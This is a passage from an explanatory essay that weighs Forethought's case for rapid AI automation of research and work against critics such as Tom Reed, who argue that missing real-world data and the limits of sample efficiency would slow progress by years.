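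The distinction is sound, but most of these examples are weaker evidence than Forethought's argument needs. For each game it learned, AlphaZero's algorithm needed millions of new matches and a program with the exact rules. The transformer also needed large collections of images and sound. These algorithms worked in new domains once they had enough data. Only the human example shows a learner adapting to new domains with little data, but evolution shaped humans in the physical world, while Forethought's learner would come from digital tasks.

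Forethought proposes a way to test whether a learning method transfers to new tasks. Researchers would develop the method on, for example, coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or old government computer systems, and keep revising it until it transfers well. Passing would be good evidence that the method could learn other computer work with quick results. It would be weaker evidence for work whose results take two years, because the tests would have to leave such work out.

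The last step is to gather real-world data, which Forethought expects to take months. The AI would learn from the recordings of 1,000 people in each job, and would learn the details of a particular post by shadowing the person who holds it. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. It concedes that employees may resist being replaced, that laws may restrict the use of customer data, and that some chief executives will want to keep running their companies. It relies on competition to overcome these obstacles, since firms that refuse would lose business to one that agrees.

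### What the critics dispute

A reader of Forethought's essay argued that AI may need human-like sample efficiency before it can drive an explosion, because good research judgement about a changing field has to come from a small number of recent results. The explosion, however, was supposed to produce that efficiency. Forethought replied, in effect, that AI can reach parity without human-like sample efficiency, because huge numbers of fast copies can compensate with constant checking and long reasoning while people continue to do the parts with little data. This is possible, but those parts would then limit the speed of progress, and Forethought itself calls them a major drag for a company without people.

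Tom Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. For most work, he says, the web contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Training on this material is like teaching AlphaZero with commentary on chess instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the Internet had never existed, bringing AI to today's level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are in that position now.

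Forethought also expects to collect this data from the real world, so Reed's point mainly counts against the idea that AI could become superhuman at everything inside a data centre. Reed goes further, arguing that researchers can't tell which learning algorithms are best without testing them on varied real problems. He also argues that some data, such as what customers will buy, exists only once people make their choices, so no simulation can produce it beforehand.

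*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, shows how far the two sides differ on timing. Reed told the site that AI research takes many skills that people learn only through experience, including those needed to make chips. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of recordings to begin, their first attempt would fail, and such problems would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, said there are only so many top experts to hire. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied to such worries that "The market economy will find a way." The optimists think AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics' estimates range from about five years to more than twenty.

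Even a perfect learning algorithm needs some minimum amount of data. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible strategies and the learner has no idea which one works best. Identifying it takes about ten bits of information, and a yes-or-no result gives at most one, so the learner needs about ten results. If chance makes each result misleading 40% of the time, a result gives only about 0.03 bits, and the learner needs roughly 340. A single company that gets one result a quarter would need about 85 years. Hundreds of companies that tried strategies at the same time and shared the results could find the best one in a quarter or two.

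A learner that has read a great deal can rule out most strategies beforehand. If only ten remain plausible, the number of results it needs falls to about 115. Human managers face the same limits and don't find the best strategy either, so an AI that learned as efficiently as they do could match them with the same experience. To become much better at such work, it would need results that nobody has yet.
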